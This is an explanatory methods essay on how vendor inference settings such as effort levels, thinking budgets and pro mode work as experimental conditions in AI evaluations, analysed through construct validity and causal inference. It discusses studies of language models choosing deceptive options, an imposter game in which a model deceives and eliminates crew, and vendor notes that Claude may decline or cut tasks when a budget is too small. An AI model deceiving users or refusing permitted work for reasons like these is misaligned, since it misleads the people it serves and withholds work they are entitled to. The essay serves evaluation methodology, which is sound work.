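# Vendor inference settings as experimental conditions: what effort levels, token budgets and reasoning switches manipulate in AI evaluations

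## Inference settings, experimental conditions and construct validity

An inference setting is a value that a user sends with a request to an AI model. It changes how the trained model runs without changing its weights, the numbers learned in training. Companies that sell access to large language models offer these settings mostly so that customers can trade quality against speed and cost. Safety researchers also use them in evaluations, which often need two or more conditions to compare. Researchers can easily create these conditions by running the same model at "low" and "high" effort, for example, or with reasoning on and off.

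In a hypothetical study, a research group writes 500 scenarios in which a lie would help a model finish its task, and runs all of them at low and at high effort. The model lies in 18% of runs at low effort and 30% at high effort, and the group concludes that reasoning makes models deceive. The 12-point gap may be real and the conclusion still wrong, because the group changed one word in a request, not reasoning itself. To support a claim about reasoning, the group has to know how that change affected the model's operation, which is harder to establish than the gap.

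### From the request to the reasoning

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many current models also generate reasoning tokens, in which they work through a problem before answering or between visible steps. Providers usually hide these tokens from the user but charge for them. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that users of some proprietary models see only the number of reasoning tokens. Outside researchers can therefore measure how much reasoning these models generate but can't read it.

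A request to a model is a structured message that contains the model's name, the prompt and optional fields for the inference settings. If the researcher omits a field, a default value applies. Three kinds of settings concern reasoning. An effort level is a word, such as low, medium, high or max, that indicates how much work the model should put in, and each vendor defines these words in its own way. A thinking budget is a number of tokens that serves as a target or a limit for the reasoning. A reasoning switch is meant to turn reasoning on or off.

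Researchers can also vary reasoning without these fields. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) studied whether reasoning changes how often models recommend deception. Most open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download, have no field for a budget or a level, so the researchers used the prompt to require 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of deliberation before the model chose. For Gemini 3 Flash, a proprietary Google model, they set the level to low, medium or high. The sentence counts and the levels both represent the amount of reasoning, but they manipulate the model in quite different ways.

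The result is the opposite of the invented study's. Each scenario offered an honest and a deceptive option, and honesty had a downside, such as a lost raise. When the researchers measured the model's preference without any reasoning, the honest option ranked higher about 80% of the time. Reasoning raised the probability of honesty across the model families, and longer deliberation generally raised it further. This doesn't refute the invented study, which used a different model and different scenarios, but nobody should accept the claim that "reasoning makes models deceive" just because it sounds plausible.

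### Construct validity, for tests and then for treatments

Psychologists faced this kind of problem between 1950 and 1954, when a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what a publisher should investigate before releasing a psychological test. Some tests could be validated by checking whether the score predicted the outcome the user cared about. This didn't work for a test of anxiety, because nobody had a direct measure of anxiety to compare with the score. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) worked out how to validate such tests. They called the postulated attribute behind the score a construct, and used "construct validation" to mean defending a claim that the score reflects that attribute.

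One of their examples closely resembles an effort level. A theorist who studies hunger may use the time since an animal last ate, which is easy to set and record. But if the theorist means hunger as a need of the tissues, hours without food are not equivalent to it, because they leave out other factors, such as how much energy the animal has spent. "High effort" is related to "more reasoning" in roughly the same way. The setting often increases reasoning, but the experimenter controls only the setting.

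Cronbach and Meehl also showed when a claim about a test needs evidence beyond the statistics. In their example, a test score correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The statistics are enough to support that correlation. But if someone says the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic may ask whether it measures academic ambition instead. Only further evidence can settle the matter, such as raters' judgements of tenseness, reactions to electric shock, and the absence of a link with ambition. In the invented study, "the model lied more often at high" is like the bare correlation, while "reasoning makes models deceive" is like the claim about anxiety and needs similarly varied evidence.

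All of this concerned measurements. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) is the standard account of how construct validity applies to experiments. Cook and Campbell had argued in 1979 that an experimenter must characterize the treatment as accurately as the outcome, and the 2002 book extended this to the people and the settings. Shadish and colleagues report that Cronbach credited Cook and Campbell with giving the notion of constructs its "proper breadth". Construct validity in this wider sense is the degree to which what an experimenter manipulated or measured is the construct named in the conclusion.

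Treatments need this scrutiny because they come as packages. A patient assigned to psychotherapy in a trial gets a therapist's techniques, but also the diplomas on the office wall, a payment arrangement and a room in some state of repair. The experiment tests the whole package, whichever part the researcher had in mind. Shadish and colleagues therefore distinguish internal validity, which concerns whether the package caused the difference, from construct validity, which concerns what to call the package. Their example is a run of studies in which jail sentences failed to reduce repeat offences among drunk drivers compared with fines. Researchers had described jail as the more severe punishment, but later began to doubt whether drivers experience it that way. This doubt concerned how to describe the treatments and did not change the finding of no difference.

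Experimenters use manipulation checks to measure whether a condition changed what it was supposed to change. In Leon Festinger's experiments on cognitive dissonance in the 1950s, the researchers scripted the procedure, rehearsed it meticulously and then checked whether participants had perceived it as intended. Outcomes can differ between conditions even when the check finds no difference in what was manipulated. Shadish and colleagues imagine an experiment with a more and a less credible speaker in which attitudes shift, but participants found both speakers equally credible. The investigator then has to work out what else caused the shift.

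For the invented study, the obvious check is to count the reasoning tokens used under each label. If the model averaged 400 reasoning tokens at low effort and 410 at high, extra reasoning would be unlikely to explain the 12-point increase in lying. Response time is a weaker substitute. *Reasoning-Token Spikes* cites earlier work in which time and token count correlated at 0.987 or more for models the researchers ran on their own machines, but at only 0.37 for GPT-4o, which they reached through OpenAI's servers.

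### How a setting and its description come apart

Even with a good token count, the group would still have to define reasoning. It might mean the number of tokens, the computation used, or the weighing of considerations for and against a lie. Shadish and colleagues call a failure to settle this the inadequate explication of a construct, and list it first among their threats to construct validity. Yuan and colleagues define reasoning as the generation of deliberative tokens before a final recommendation, and their further experiments show how much depends on that choice.

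The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash reasoning traces from another model, Gemma 27B, cut off just before the decision became visible, and had it predict the decision. It was right about 97% of the time for traces that ended in honesty, but only about 53% of the time, roughly chance, for traces that ended in deception, even though the truncated traces averaged nearly a thousand words. So the written reasoning can't fully account for the decisions. Deceptive answers also flipped far more readily than honest ones when the researchers reworded the scenario, resampled the answer or added random noise to the model's internal activity. They suggest that deceptive answers sit in small, unstable regions of the model's space of possible answers, and that generating tokens tends to move the model out of them. If that is right, a good part of the effect comes from this movement, and "thinking it over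 makes the model honest" is a misleading summary even of an experiment that varied the length of the reasoning quite directly.

Construct confounding is the most serious threat to validity for effort levels. It occurs when one operation changes several things and the conclusion mentions only one. *Lies We Can See* (2026) provides an example from a game in which a hidden imposter tries to eliminate the crew before the crew completes its missions. When the experimenters raised GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort to high and left the rest of the agent's configuration alone, its win rate as the imposter fell from 58% to 21% (5 wins in 24 matches). The plans from the high-effort matches suggest that the imposter kept putting off its attacks until no witness was near, which gave the crew time to get on with its missions. Only two of the five wins involved a successful kill, and the other three came about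 because the match reached its step limit. The lower win rate is therefore weak evidence that more reasoning makes a model a worse deceiver. Higher effort shifted the strategy towards waiting, which put the imposter at a disadvantage in this game but might have helped it under different time limits.

Yuan and colleagues found that asking a model to reason could move it towards the honest answer before it had generated any reasoning. A condition that uses an instruction to elicit reasoning therefore confounds the effect of the instruction with that of the reasoning, much as a drug trial without a placebo confounds the effect of taking a pill with that of the drug.

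Using only one operation to represent a construct carries a risk that Shadish and colleagues call mono-operation bias. They suggest that an experimenter studying whether expertise makes a speaker persuasive might use three fictitious experts of different sorts and see whether they have the same effect. The invented group varied reasoning in only one way. If it varied the amount of reasoning by an effort level, a token budget and an instruction in the prompt, and lying rose each time, it could argue that reasoning is what the three have in common. *Think Before You Lie* partly does this, since it uses both sentence counts and effort levels, although on different models.

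A study that compares two effort labels tests only two levels of reasoning, while a general claim about reasoning also covers the levels below, between and above them. Low effort may already involve a good deal of reasoning, which would leave the study without a no-reasoning condition. Lying might increase from low to medium effort and decrease at high, or increase up to high and decrease beyond it. Shadish and colleagues call this error confounding a construct with its levels, and they recommend using several levels of the treatment, as the series of 1, 4, 16 and 64 sentences does.

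### One label, several treatments

A related problem arises in causal inference, where the usual framework assumes that each person has one definite outcome under each treatment. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, examined what happens when this assumption fails because a treatment has several versions. In their main example, a patient is assigned first to surgery and then to a surgeon. Because surgeons differ in skill, "the outcome under surgery" has no single value until the surgeon is specified.

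In their notation, Y(a, k) is the outcome when treatment a arrives in version k. If Y(a, k) is the same for every k, the versions don't matter for that outcome, though they may matter for another. In the AI case, a is the label and k is whatever the system then does, including how many reasoning tokens it generates and which revision of the model answers. Two versions of "high" could give equal accuracy in arithmetic but very different rates of lying.

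A treatment also has many versions when a researcher defines it by splitting a continuous quantity in two. VanderWeele and Hernan discuss a study that asked how common coronary heart disease would be if everyone exercised at least 30 minutes a day, compared with how common it actually was. They treat "at least 30 minutes" and "less than 30 minutes" as two treatments, each with many versions. The first includes 30 minutes, 31 minutes and so on, so its effect depends on how exercise times are distributed within the group. Similarly, an average of 2,400 reasoning tokens at high effort could mean 2,400 on every scenario, or 300 on half of them and 4,500 on the rest, and there is no reason to expect both to have the same effect on lying.

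What the two authors prove is in part reassuring. Let K(a) be the version that a person would in fact receive under treatment a. The overall effect of treatment a against treatment b is then

E[Y(a, K(a))] − E[Y(b, K(b))]

where E stands for the average over the population. If the experimenter assigns a and b at random, the ordinary comparison of group averages estimates this quantity correctly, even without any record of who received which version. The price comes in the interpretation. "Treatment is better than control" now holds only relative to the prevailing way of handing out versions, and it can be true on average while some seldom-used version of the control would beat every version of the treatment. For a hospital the prevailing way is its surgical rota. For a commercial model it is whatever the provider's system currently does with the word "high", which the provider can change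 without the researcher's involvement.

### The effect of the label and the effect of reasoning

The invented study therefore involves two different quantities. Let Y be 1 if a run contains a lie and 0 if it doesn't, and let do(·) mark a value that the researcher imposes, as opposed to one that the researcher merely observes. The label effect is

E[Y | do(high)] − E[Y | do(low)]

and the group can estimate it well. It controls the label completely. It can send every scenario under both labels, in random order and many times over, and subtract one rate from the other. It needs enough runs, and it must not let anything else differ between the conditions. If it collected the low-effort runs in March and the high-effort runs in June, for example, the date would have influenced both which label the model got and which revision of the model answered. VanderWeele and Hernan show that a common cause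 of treatment and version like this one biases the estimate unless the analyst adjusts for it, and that random assignment removes it. With that taken care of, the 12 points are sound.

For the effect of reasoning, let R be the number of reasoning tokens and V everything else about the run that the label can alter, such as how long the model persists with a plan. The quantity is

E[Y | do(R = r₂, V = v)] − E[Y | do(R = r₁, V = v)]

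that is, the change in lying when the amount of reasoning goes from r₁ to r₂ and the rest stays put. The group never imposed a value of R. It sent a label, and R and V both came out of the run.

If runs are compared by reasoning tokens instead of by label, a correlation between longer reasoning and lying would not show that reasoning leads to lies, because lying may itself take more tokens. *Reasoning-Token Spikes* reports an experiment in which researchers prompted models to answer truthfully or untruthfully and counted the reasoning tokens. Untruthful answers took more tokens across nearly all the types of reasoning and moral domains tested. In an example from Gemma, an open-weight model, the untruthful condition includes a final check that the chosen option is false, whereas in the truthful condition the model just picks the letter.

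Observing an amount of reasoning that arises by itself also does not show what happens when someone imposes that amount. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* illustrates this with mothers who start breastfeeding. Some continue for three months and others stop sooner, and mothers who choose to start may continue for a different length of time from those induced to start by a programme. Similarly, scenarios on which a model reasons at length by itself differ from scenarios on which a setting makes it do so. The first group is probably harder, for example.

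Economists have a cleverer repair, which is to use the effort label as an instrument for the number of reasoning tokens. Suppose the model averaged 400 reasoning tokens at low effort and 2,400 at high. Dividing the 12-point increase in lying by the 2,000 extra tokens gives 0.6 points per 100 tokens. This estimate is valid if each additional token has the same effect and, more importantly, if the label affects lying only through the number of tokens. But suppose high effort also directly makes the model more persistent in finishing its task. If persistence adds 12 points of lying, the tokens add nothing, whereas if it removes 8 points, the tokens add 20. The data from the two conditions look identical in all these cases, so running more scenarios won't distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires an experiment that varies reasoning and persistence separately.

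The label effect is still useful to know. VanderWeele and Hernan point out that a patient who can't choose the surgeon needs to know the average result of surgery across surgeons. A company deciding whether to run its customer service agent at low or high effort is in the same position. It can choose only the label, so it needs a result such as "this model, from this provider, lied in 30% of runs at high and 18% at low." Problems arise when someone assumes that reasoning caused the difference and applies the result to another vendor's model or to the next revision of the same one.

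### What AI evaluation has examined so far

Construct validity is now often discussed in AI evaluation, mostly in its original sense, as a property of tests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences. Twenty-nine experts coded the articles for the phenomenon each meant to measure, the task, the scoring and the claims. About 78% of the articles defined their phenomenon, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, including definitions of harmlessness. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Comparisons between effort levels also need uncertainty estimates, because without them even the label effect is in doubt.

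Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined statistical methods for extracting underlying capabilities from many benchmark scores and found that the "capabilities" from one widely used method were often a proxy for model size. The hunger problem therefore also arises in measurement.

The invented group has to show both that its scenarios measure deception, which is the kind of question Bean and colleagues ask about benchmarks, and that its labels manipulated reasoning. Showing one does not establish the other. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, measure deception by counting how often a model recommends a deceptive option, which avoids the dispute over whether a model can intend to deceive. But this count does not show what Gemini 3 Flash did differently when the researchers changed "low" to "high".

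## Effort levels: what "low", "high" and "max" change

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer effort levels, but none promises a particular amount of reasoning at any level. Anthropic's guide for its Claude models, *Effort*, defines the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". OpenAI writes that its setting "guides the model on how much to think". Google calls its version the thinking level. Basu Mallick and Schmid (2025) introduced it in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* as a control on the "maximum depth" of the model's reasoning, which suggests a limit, but added that Gemini 3 treats the levels as relative guidelines, not strict token guarantees.

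The vendors differ more on what the effort level is meant to control. OpenAI and Google describe it as a control on reasoning. Anthropic applies it to every token the model generates, including the visible answer and tool calls (structured requests by which a model runs a search, edits a file or uses another program). A researcher who raises Claude's effort from low to high therefore changes more things at once, by design, than one who does the same with an OpenAI model.

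The accepted level names vary by model as well as by vendor. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists only low and high for Gemini 3 Pro, but minimal, low, medium and high for Gemini 3.6 Flash. It does not cover the Gemini 4 series, but *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, gives the levels for one of the newest models in that series.

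| Vendor and date | Accepted levels | What the level governs | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, late 2026 (models up to Claude Fable 5.2) | low, medium, high, xhigh, max; some models lack xhigh or max | Reasoning, visible text and tool calls | No, it is a signal to the model |
| OpenAI, late 2026 (models up to GPT-6.2) | none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh, max; each model takes a subset | How much the model reasons | No, the model also adapts to the task at each level |
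| Google, from November 2025 (Gemini 3 series) | minimal, low, medium, high; each model takes a subset | Depth of reasoning before the response | No, it is a relative guideline |
| Google, November 2026 (Gemini 4 Neon) | low, medium, high, xhigh | Presumably the same as for Gemini 3 | Presumably the same as for Gemini 3 |

### What changes along with the reasoning

Anthropic reports that Claude models at lower effort tend to make fewer tool calls, combine several operations into one call, and act without first announcing what they will do. At higher effort, they may explain a plan first and write fuller summaries and more code comments.

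These differences could easily distort a study of deception. Suppose some of the invented group's scenarios require the model to look up a customer's order before replying. A model that skips the lookup and tells the customer the order has shipped would count as having lied. It might do this more often at low effort because it looks things up less, which would raise the lying rate at low effort and hide part of any effect of the extra reasoning at high effort.

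According to Anthropic's notes on individual models, low effort makes Claude Haiku 5.5, the company's small and fast model, more likely to skip a search, skip a check or stop early when it works from a long agent prompt. Anthropic also reports that lower effort keeps Claude Opus 4.7 to what the user asked for. A study of whether agents overstep their instructions would measure this difference directly and might attribute it to reasoning.

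Although effort generally affects all tokens, Anthropic writes that it "barely changes" the length of Claude Fable 5.2's replies and does not reliably shorten those of Claude Opus 5. For both models, it advises users to control length through the prompt. If a grader favours long answers, changing the effort level should therefore affect the grades less on these two models. Researchers have to check this for each model, because the general description suggests the opposite.

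Effort also changes how often a Claude model reasons. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the model skips reasoning on simple tasks at low, and reasons on most requests that benefit from it at high. Even at xhigh and max, the model can skip reasoning in an agent task when a request only processes the result of a tool call. Reasoning per request also tends to shrink as the conversation grows, so "max" may be a weaker treatment on the fortieth step of a task than on the first.

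A higher average at high effort may therefore come from longer reasoning on every scenario, or from reasoning on scenarios that had none at low effort. The invented group would need the count for each run to tell these apart.

The documented meaning of a level can change. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, with Claude Opus 4.8 in its examples, stated that Claude "always thinks" at xhigh and max. The current version says only that Claude thinks more readily at those levels. A researcher who had chosen max to ensure that every request involved reasoning could no longer cite the documentation as support. The wording doesn't show whether the models changed or Anthropic corrected its description.

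### How a level gets into a model

The clearest public example of the mechanism is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. A short program called a chat template turns the messages and settings in a request into one continuous text for the model to read. The gpt-oss template writes a line such as "Reasoning: high" into the system prompt, the block of instructions before the conversation, and the model reads it like any other text. No mechanism enforces a reasoning-token limit for each level.

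The line has an effect because OpenAI trained the models to reason at greater length after "high" than after "low". OpenAI has not published the details. A simple scheme would penalize long reasoning more heavily when the line is "low", but that is a guess.

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss gives scores for each effort level. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school students, the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 50.4% at low, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high without tools. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 67.1%, 73.1% and 80.1%. OpenAI also reported that average reasoning length rises with the level, and that the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, used more than 20,000 reasoning tokens per AIME problem, presumably at high, the level used for the card's main results. Changing a single line of text can therefore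 greatly change both the length of the reasoning and the score, at least on hard problems.

The effort conditions in gpt-oss differ by one word in the prompt, so any difference in results is an effect of that word. Because the word comes before any reasoning, it could influence the answer directly. This is a serious possibility, since Yuan and colleagues found that a request to reason can shift a model towards honesty before it has reasoned. With open weights, a researcher can investigate it by keeping the prompt at "high", inserting reasoning that the model generated at "low", and letting the model answer from there. If the model still lies at the rate seen in the ordinary "high" condition, and not at the "low" rate, the extra reasoning tokens were not responsible for the difference.

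Other open models have much coarser scales. The chat template for Hy4 Preview, which Tencent released in August 2026, accepts only "high" and "no_think" and raises an error for any other value (Willison, 2026). Mistral Small 4 takes "none" or "high". In both models, "high" just means that reasoning is on.

For closed models the evidence is indirect. Anthropic explains that its system writes the effort value into the prompt, and gives a small demonstration. The provider can store its processing of the beginning of a prompt and reuse it in later requests, as long as the beginning stays the same. In the demonstration, a second request at the same effort level reused 3,546 stored tokens. A third request lowered the effort on Claude Opus 5.5 from medium to low, reused none of these tokens, and had to store them all again. We would expect this if the effort level appears in the text before the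 user's message, as it does in gpt-oss.

Outsiders can't see what text Anthropic inserts or how training rewarded the model's response to it. They also can't tell whether a level changes anything outside the prompt, such as how the system picks each token. OpenAI's and Google's guides describe what the levels are for, but not how a level reaches the model. OpenAI's closed models could plausibly work like gpt-oss, though the company may well have changed its method since 2025.

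### Ordered labels without fixed distances

The levels form an ordinal scale, which ranks things without fixing the distances between them. Going from low to medium raised gpt-oss-120b's AIME score by 29.6 points, and going from medium to high raised it by another 12.5. On GPQA Diamond, the same two steps raised the score by 6.0 and 7.0 points. Because the spacing differs between tests, a researcher can't code the levels as 1, 2 and 3 and fit a straight line through them.

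Token use is just as uneven. Willison routinely asks new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a format that describes pictures in code. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen used 5,311 output tokens at high and 31,477 at xhigh, nearly six times as many. Gemini 4 Neon used 9,691 at high and 26,546 at xhigh, about 2.7 times as many. Gemini 4 Carbon used 20,305 at high, almost four times as many as Hydrogen used at high. These are single drawings, and another attempt could give quite different numbers, but they give reason not to assume that the step from high to xhigh is small, even within one vendor's range.

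The meaning of a level can also change when a vendor replaces a model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same five levels as its predecessor, Sonnet 5, but Anthropic calibrated them differently, so the same level doesn't produce the same amount of reasoning on both. The company describes Sonnet 5 at medium as comparable to the earlier Sonnet 4.6 at high, and says Opus 4.7 follows the levels more strictly than Opus 4.6 did, especially at low and medium. It repeatedly advises running a new effort sweep (the same tasks at every level) instead of carrying a setting over. If a safety team found a difference in deception between Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5, both at high, part of it could come from the recalibration.

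Holding the rank constant doesn't solve this, because vendors add levels at the top. In September 2026, high was Gemini 4 Argon's highest level. Google then introduced xhigh with Hydrogen, so high is the second-highest level on later models that have xhigh. Ranks are even less comparable between vendors. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), that model averaged 62,000 output tokens per task at high, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 27,000 at max and reached the same overall score.

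More effort doesn't always give a better result. On GDP.pdf, a benchmark that Artificial Analysis cites for visual reasoning and presentation quality, Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% at high and 28.0% at xhigh. Without a margin of error, it is hard to tell how much this one reversal means. Anthropic also describes the gains above high on Claude Fable 5.2 as uneven and dependent on the task, and warns that max can lead Opus 4.7 to overthink some tasks that need structured output. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do, as in a test for dangerous capabilities, therefore can't test only at the top level.

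### Pro mode: more work at the same level

OpenAI has a second setting that changes how much work goes into an answer. Its GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models run in standard mode by default or in pro mode, which is for difficult tasks that need what OpenAI calls "more model work". Pro mode takes longer and uses more tokens. The mode selects the kind of execution, and the effort level controls how much the model reasons within it. The two settings are independent, so a request can combine pro mode with low effort or standard mode with high effort.

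OpenAI's description does not specify what the extra work consists of. The system might make several attempts at a problem and choose or merge the best of them, or run one long attempt with additional checks. The difference matters for a study of reasoning because if pro mode ran five attempts of 2,000 tokens each, the total would be 10,000 tokens, although no attempt had reasoned for longer than 2,000. OpenAI combines all the work behind the final answer into one total and bills for it, so the token count alone would not show whether the tokens came from one attempt or several.

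Describing a condition only as "GPT-6 Sol at high effort" is therefore incomplete, because two quite different treatments fit that description. Pro mode also makes the effort level a less reliable measure of the total computation behind an answer, because at least at OpenAI, a user can increase that total without changing the level.

### Ceiling, multiplier or signal

Researchers disagree about how an effort level controls reasoning. It may set a ceiling, so that the model reasons for as long as a problem requires, up to a limit. Or it may act as a multiplier, lengthening or shortening the reasoning on every problem in the same proportion. In a study of agents, Sun and colleagues found that effort acts like a multiplier. Anthropic calls effort a "signal", which is a weaker claim than either, since the model may respond to a signal differently on each problem.

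The first two ideas make predictions that one can write down. Let Nᵢ be the number of tokens the model would naturally use on problem i, and let Lᵢ(e) be the number it uses at effort level e. Then

ceiling: Lᵢ(e) = min(Nᵢ, Cₑ)

multiplier: Lᵢ(e) = mₑ × Nᵢ

where Cₑ is the limit and mₑ the factor that belongs to the level. Take three problems with natural lengths of 50, 800 and 5,000 tokens. With a ceiling of 1,000 at low and 8,000 at high, the first two problems take exactly as long at either level, and only the third changes, from 1,000 tokens to 5,000. With a factor of 1 at low and 3 at high, all three become three times as long. In both cases the absolute difference is largest on the longest problem, so finding such a pattern doesn't decide between them. The ratio on short problems does.

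Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, argue for the ceiling. Their main subject was a resemblance between models and people. Earlier research had found that a model generates more reasoning tokens on the problems that take people longer to solve, and Hu and Wang wanted to know whether this alignment depends on the effort level. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high on six tasks:

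- arithmetic written in digits (84 problems)
- arithmetic written in words (84)
- syllogisms (32)
- Logic-ALE, in which the model judges whether statements are consistent (20)
- relational reasoning, such as inferring from two comparisons how a third must come out (84)
- intuitive judgements about the causes of events in short stories (144)

They used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so that repeated runs should give the same text.

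Hu and Wang were more careful than most evaluators who use effort levels. Before looking at the alignment, they ran a manipulation check. For each model and task, they divided the average number of reasoning tokens at high effort by the average at low effort. Without this check, a stable alignment could simply mean that the effort setting had not changed how much the models reasoned.

On arithmetic, in digits and in words, the ratio was about 1.0 for both models. The levels made a larger absolute difference on Logic-ALE and relational reasoning, where the models reason for longer, but this was still small compared with the differences between tasks. Accuracy hardly changed, and neither did the alignment with human response times, with average correlations (on a transformed scale) of 0.570 at low, 0.567 at medium and 0.562 at high. Hu and Wang acknowledge that the formal tests of stability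 were inconclusive. The Bayes factors, which compare the evidence for an effect with the evidence for none, were between 0.41 and 0.43, and by convention a value must be under one third to count as at least moderate evidence for no effect.

Hu and Wang also found that the models reasoned for longer on harder arithmetic, for instance with three numbers instead of two, in 47 of 48 comparisons across the three effort levels. From all this they conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its reasoning over problems, and that the effort level only sets an upper budget.

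The stable alignment within tasks does not rule out that effort simply multiplies every token count. Hu and Wang correlated the logarithm of the token count with the logarithm of human response time. If effort tripled every count, each logarithm would rise by log 3, and adding a constant to every value leaves a correlation unchanged. Only the manipulation check provides evidence against a multiplier, and on arithmetic that evidence is clear, provided that the models received the three different levels.

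However, the check doesn't establish that effort levels set a ceiling. A simpler explanation is that easy problems, such as adding two small numbers, leave a model little to reason about at any effort level. High effort could then still actively lengthen the reasoning on hard problems, by more than lifting a limit would explain. Arithmetic can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict a ratio near 1.

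If low effort puts a ceiling on reasoning length, many of the longest pieces of reasoning should stop at around the same length, while the shorter ones should be the same at every level. Hu and Wang report averages for each task, which can't show this pattern. The models used the most tokens on the intuitive judgements, so a ceiling should affect that task first, but they don't list it among the tasks with the larger differences. If average length barely changes even on the longest tasks, any ceiling can't have limited much, and the evidence supports a ceiling no better than it supports a setting with no effect.

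The known mechanism also makes a ceiling less likely, because gpt-oss receives its level as a word in the prompt and no limit exists outside the model. The model could have learned to behave as if there were one, but the AIME scores suggest that it responds to the level much more strongly than Hu and Wang saw. The setting takes a model from 50.4% to 92.5% on one test and leaves it almost unchanged on another, so its effect more likely depends on the difficulty of the problems.

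The effort setting may not have reached the models at all. The gpt-oss template fills in "medium" when it receives no level, so if software between the experimenters and the model had dropped the field, all three conditions would have run at medium. The ratio would then have been near 1 on every task, with no change in accuracy or alignment, as in most of the results. Intermediate software can also alter the setting. Vercel's gateway, for example, has a shared effort setting that turns every level except low into "high" on Gemini 3 models.

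If the effort setting had failed completely, the three conditions would have been identical, and greedy decoding should have given identical results. The results differed slightly, most of all on Logic-ALE and relational reasoning, which is some evidence against a complete failure. But servers that process many requests together introduce small rounding differences, which can change the output even with greedy decoding, and longer reasoning gives them more chances to do so. Hu and Wang also cite Vankov and colleagues, who changed the effort level of gpt-oss-120b and found negligible effects on accuracy in five of six tasks. This makes an error in one laboratory a less likely explanation, though the finding could equally reflect easy tasks.

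The paper doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't describe how the models were run or report any check of the final prompt. One small clue suggests that other software was involved. Hu and Wang counted the tokens between "think" markers, but gpt-oss by itself puts its reasoning in a separate channel named "analysis". Unless the researchers relabelled the output themselves, other software probably converted it, and that software may also have handled the effort level.

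The paper rules out fairly little. If the effort levels reached the model, effort in gpt-oss is not a uniform multiplier on length, because the arithmetic responses didn't get longer. Effort could still multiply length on harder problems, or affect the model only when there is something left to work out, or the setting may never have reached the model. The arithmetic result seems most likely to be due to the tasks being easy, while a setting that didn't reach the model remains a possible explanation for the other results. Adding a few AIME problems to the same set-up would help a lot in deciding between these explanations. If length and score still didn't change between low and high, the setting almost certainly wasn't reaching the model.

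The vendors' descriptions don't support treating an effort level as purely a ceiling on reasoning either. Anthropic writes that at lower levels Claude still reasons on sufficiently difficult problems, but less than it would at higher levels "for the same problem". OpenAI describes models that, at every level, use fewer tokens for simple tasks and more for complex ones. Neither vendor gives a formula, and how effort levels affect reasoning may differ between models.

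The invented group could find out which account fits its model by plotting, for each of its 500 scenarios, the reasoning tokens at high against those at low. Under a ceiling, the short scenarios would lie on the diagonal and the long ones would form a vertical line at the low-effort limit. Under a multiplier, all of them would lie along one line steeper than the diagonal. A ceiling would leave the amount of reasoning on the short scenarios unchanged, so if lying rose on those too, something else must have raised it.

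## Thinking budgets and output caps

Evaluators use "token budget" for three different things, and only one of them directly limits reasoning. A thinking budget looks more exact than an effort level because it is a number of tokens. But if the invented group set a budget of 1,000 tokens in one condition and 8,000 in the other, whether it had directly manipulated the amount of reasoning would depend on which kind of budget it set.

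A target is a number in the text the model reads. The model may use it to plan its work, but nothing automatic happens when the model reaches it. A reasoning limit counts only reasoning tokens. When the model reaches that limit, the software running it ends the reasoning and makes the model answer. An output cap counts everything the model generates in a response, and generation stops at the cap even if the answer has not begun.

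| Kind of budget | What it counts | What happens when the model reaches it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Reasoning, or all the work on a task | Nothing automatic; the model may wrap up early or overrun | A number in the prompt; Anthropic's task budgets |
| Reasoning limit | Reasoning only | The software closes the reasoning and the model answers | Qwen3's thinking budget; budget forcing |
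| Output cap | Reasoning and visible output together | The response stops, with or without an answer | OpenAI's `max_output_tokens`; Anthropic's `max_tokens` |

### What the vendors' numbers do

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token target that is "a soft hint, not a hard cap". The setting, which Anthropic is testing on four Claude models, shows Claude a running countdown in the conversation of the tokens left for its reasoning, tool calls, tool results and text. Anthropic warns that Claude may decline a task, reduce its scope or stop early if the budget is clearly too small. This could badly mislead a study of whether agents refuse harmful tasks, because some refusals would be caused by the budget rather than the harm.

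Google's Gemini 2.5 models take a numeric `thinkingBudget`, which ranges from 128 to 32,768 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro and goes up to 24,576 for the smaller Flash models. A value of 0 turns reasoning off on the models that allow it, and −1 lets the model adjust the amount of reasoning to the request. The budget isn't a strict limit. Google writes that the model "might overflow or underflow the token budget", and Google Cloud's *Thinking*, which documents the same parameter for business customers, describes it as a soft upper limit.

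Google Cloud also states that the model reasons for at most 8,192 tokens when a request sets no budget. A researcher who omits the budget to get an "unlimited" condition may therefore allow less reasoning than one who sets it to 24,576. For Gemini 3, Google replaced budgets with levels. It still accepts the old parameter but warns of unexpected performance on Gemini 3 Pro.

Anthropic changed the documented meaning of its older setting, `budget_tokens`, before withdrawing it from newer models. In mid-2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* defined it as the maximum number of tokens Claude could use for reasoning. The current version calls it "a target rather than a strict cap", with a minimum of 1,024 tokens. Like the effort level, the number also goes into the prompt, so the model can probably read it.

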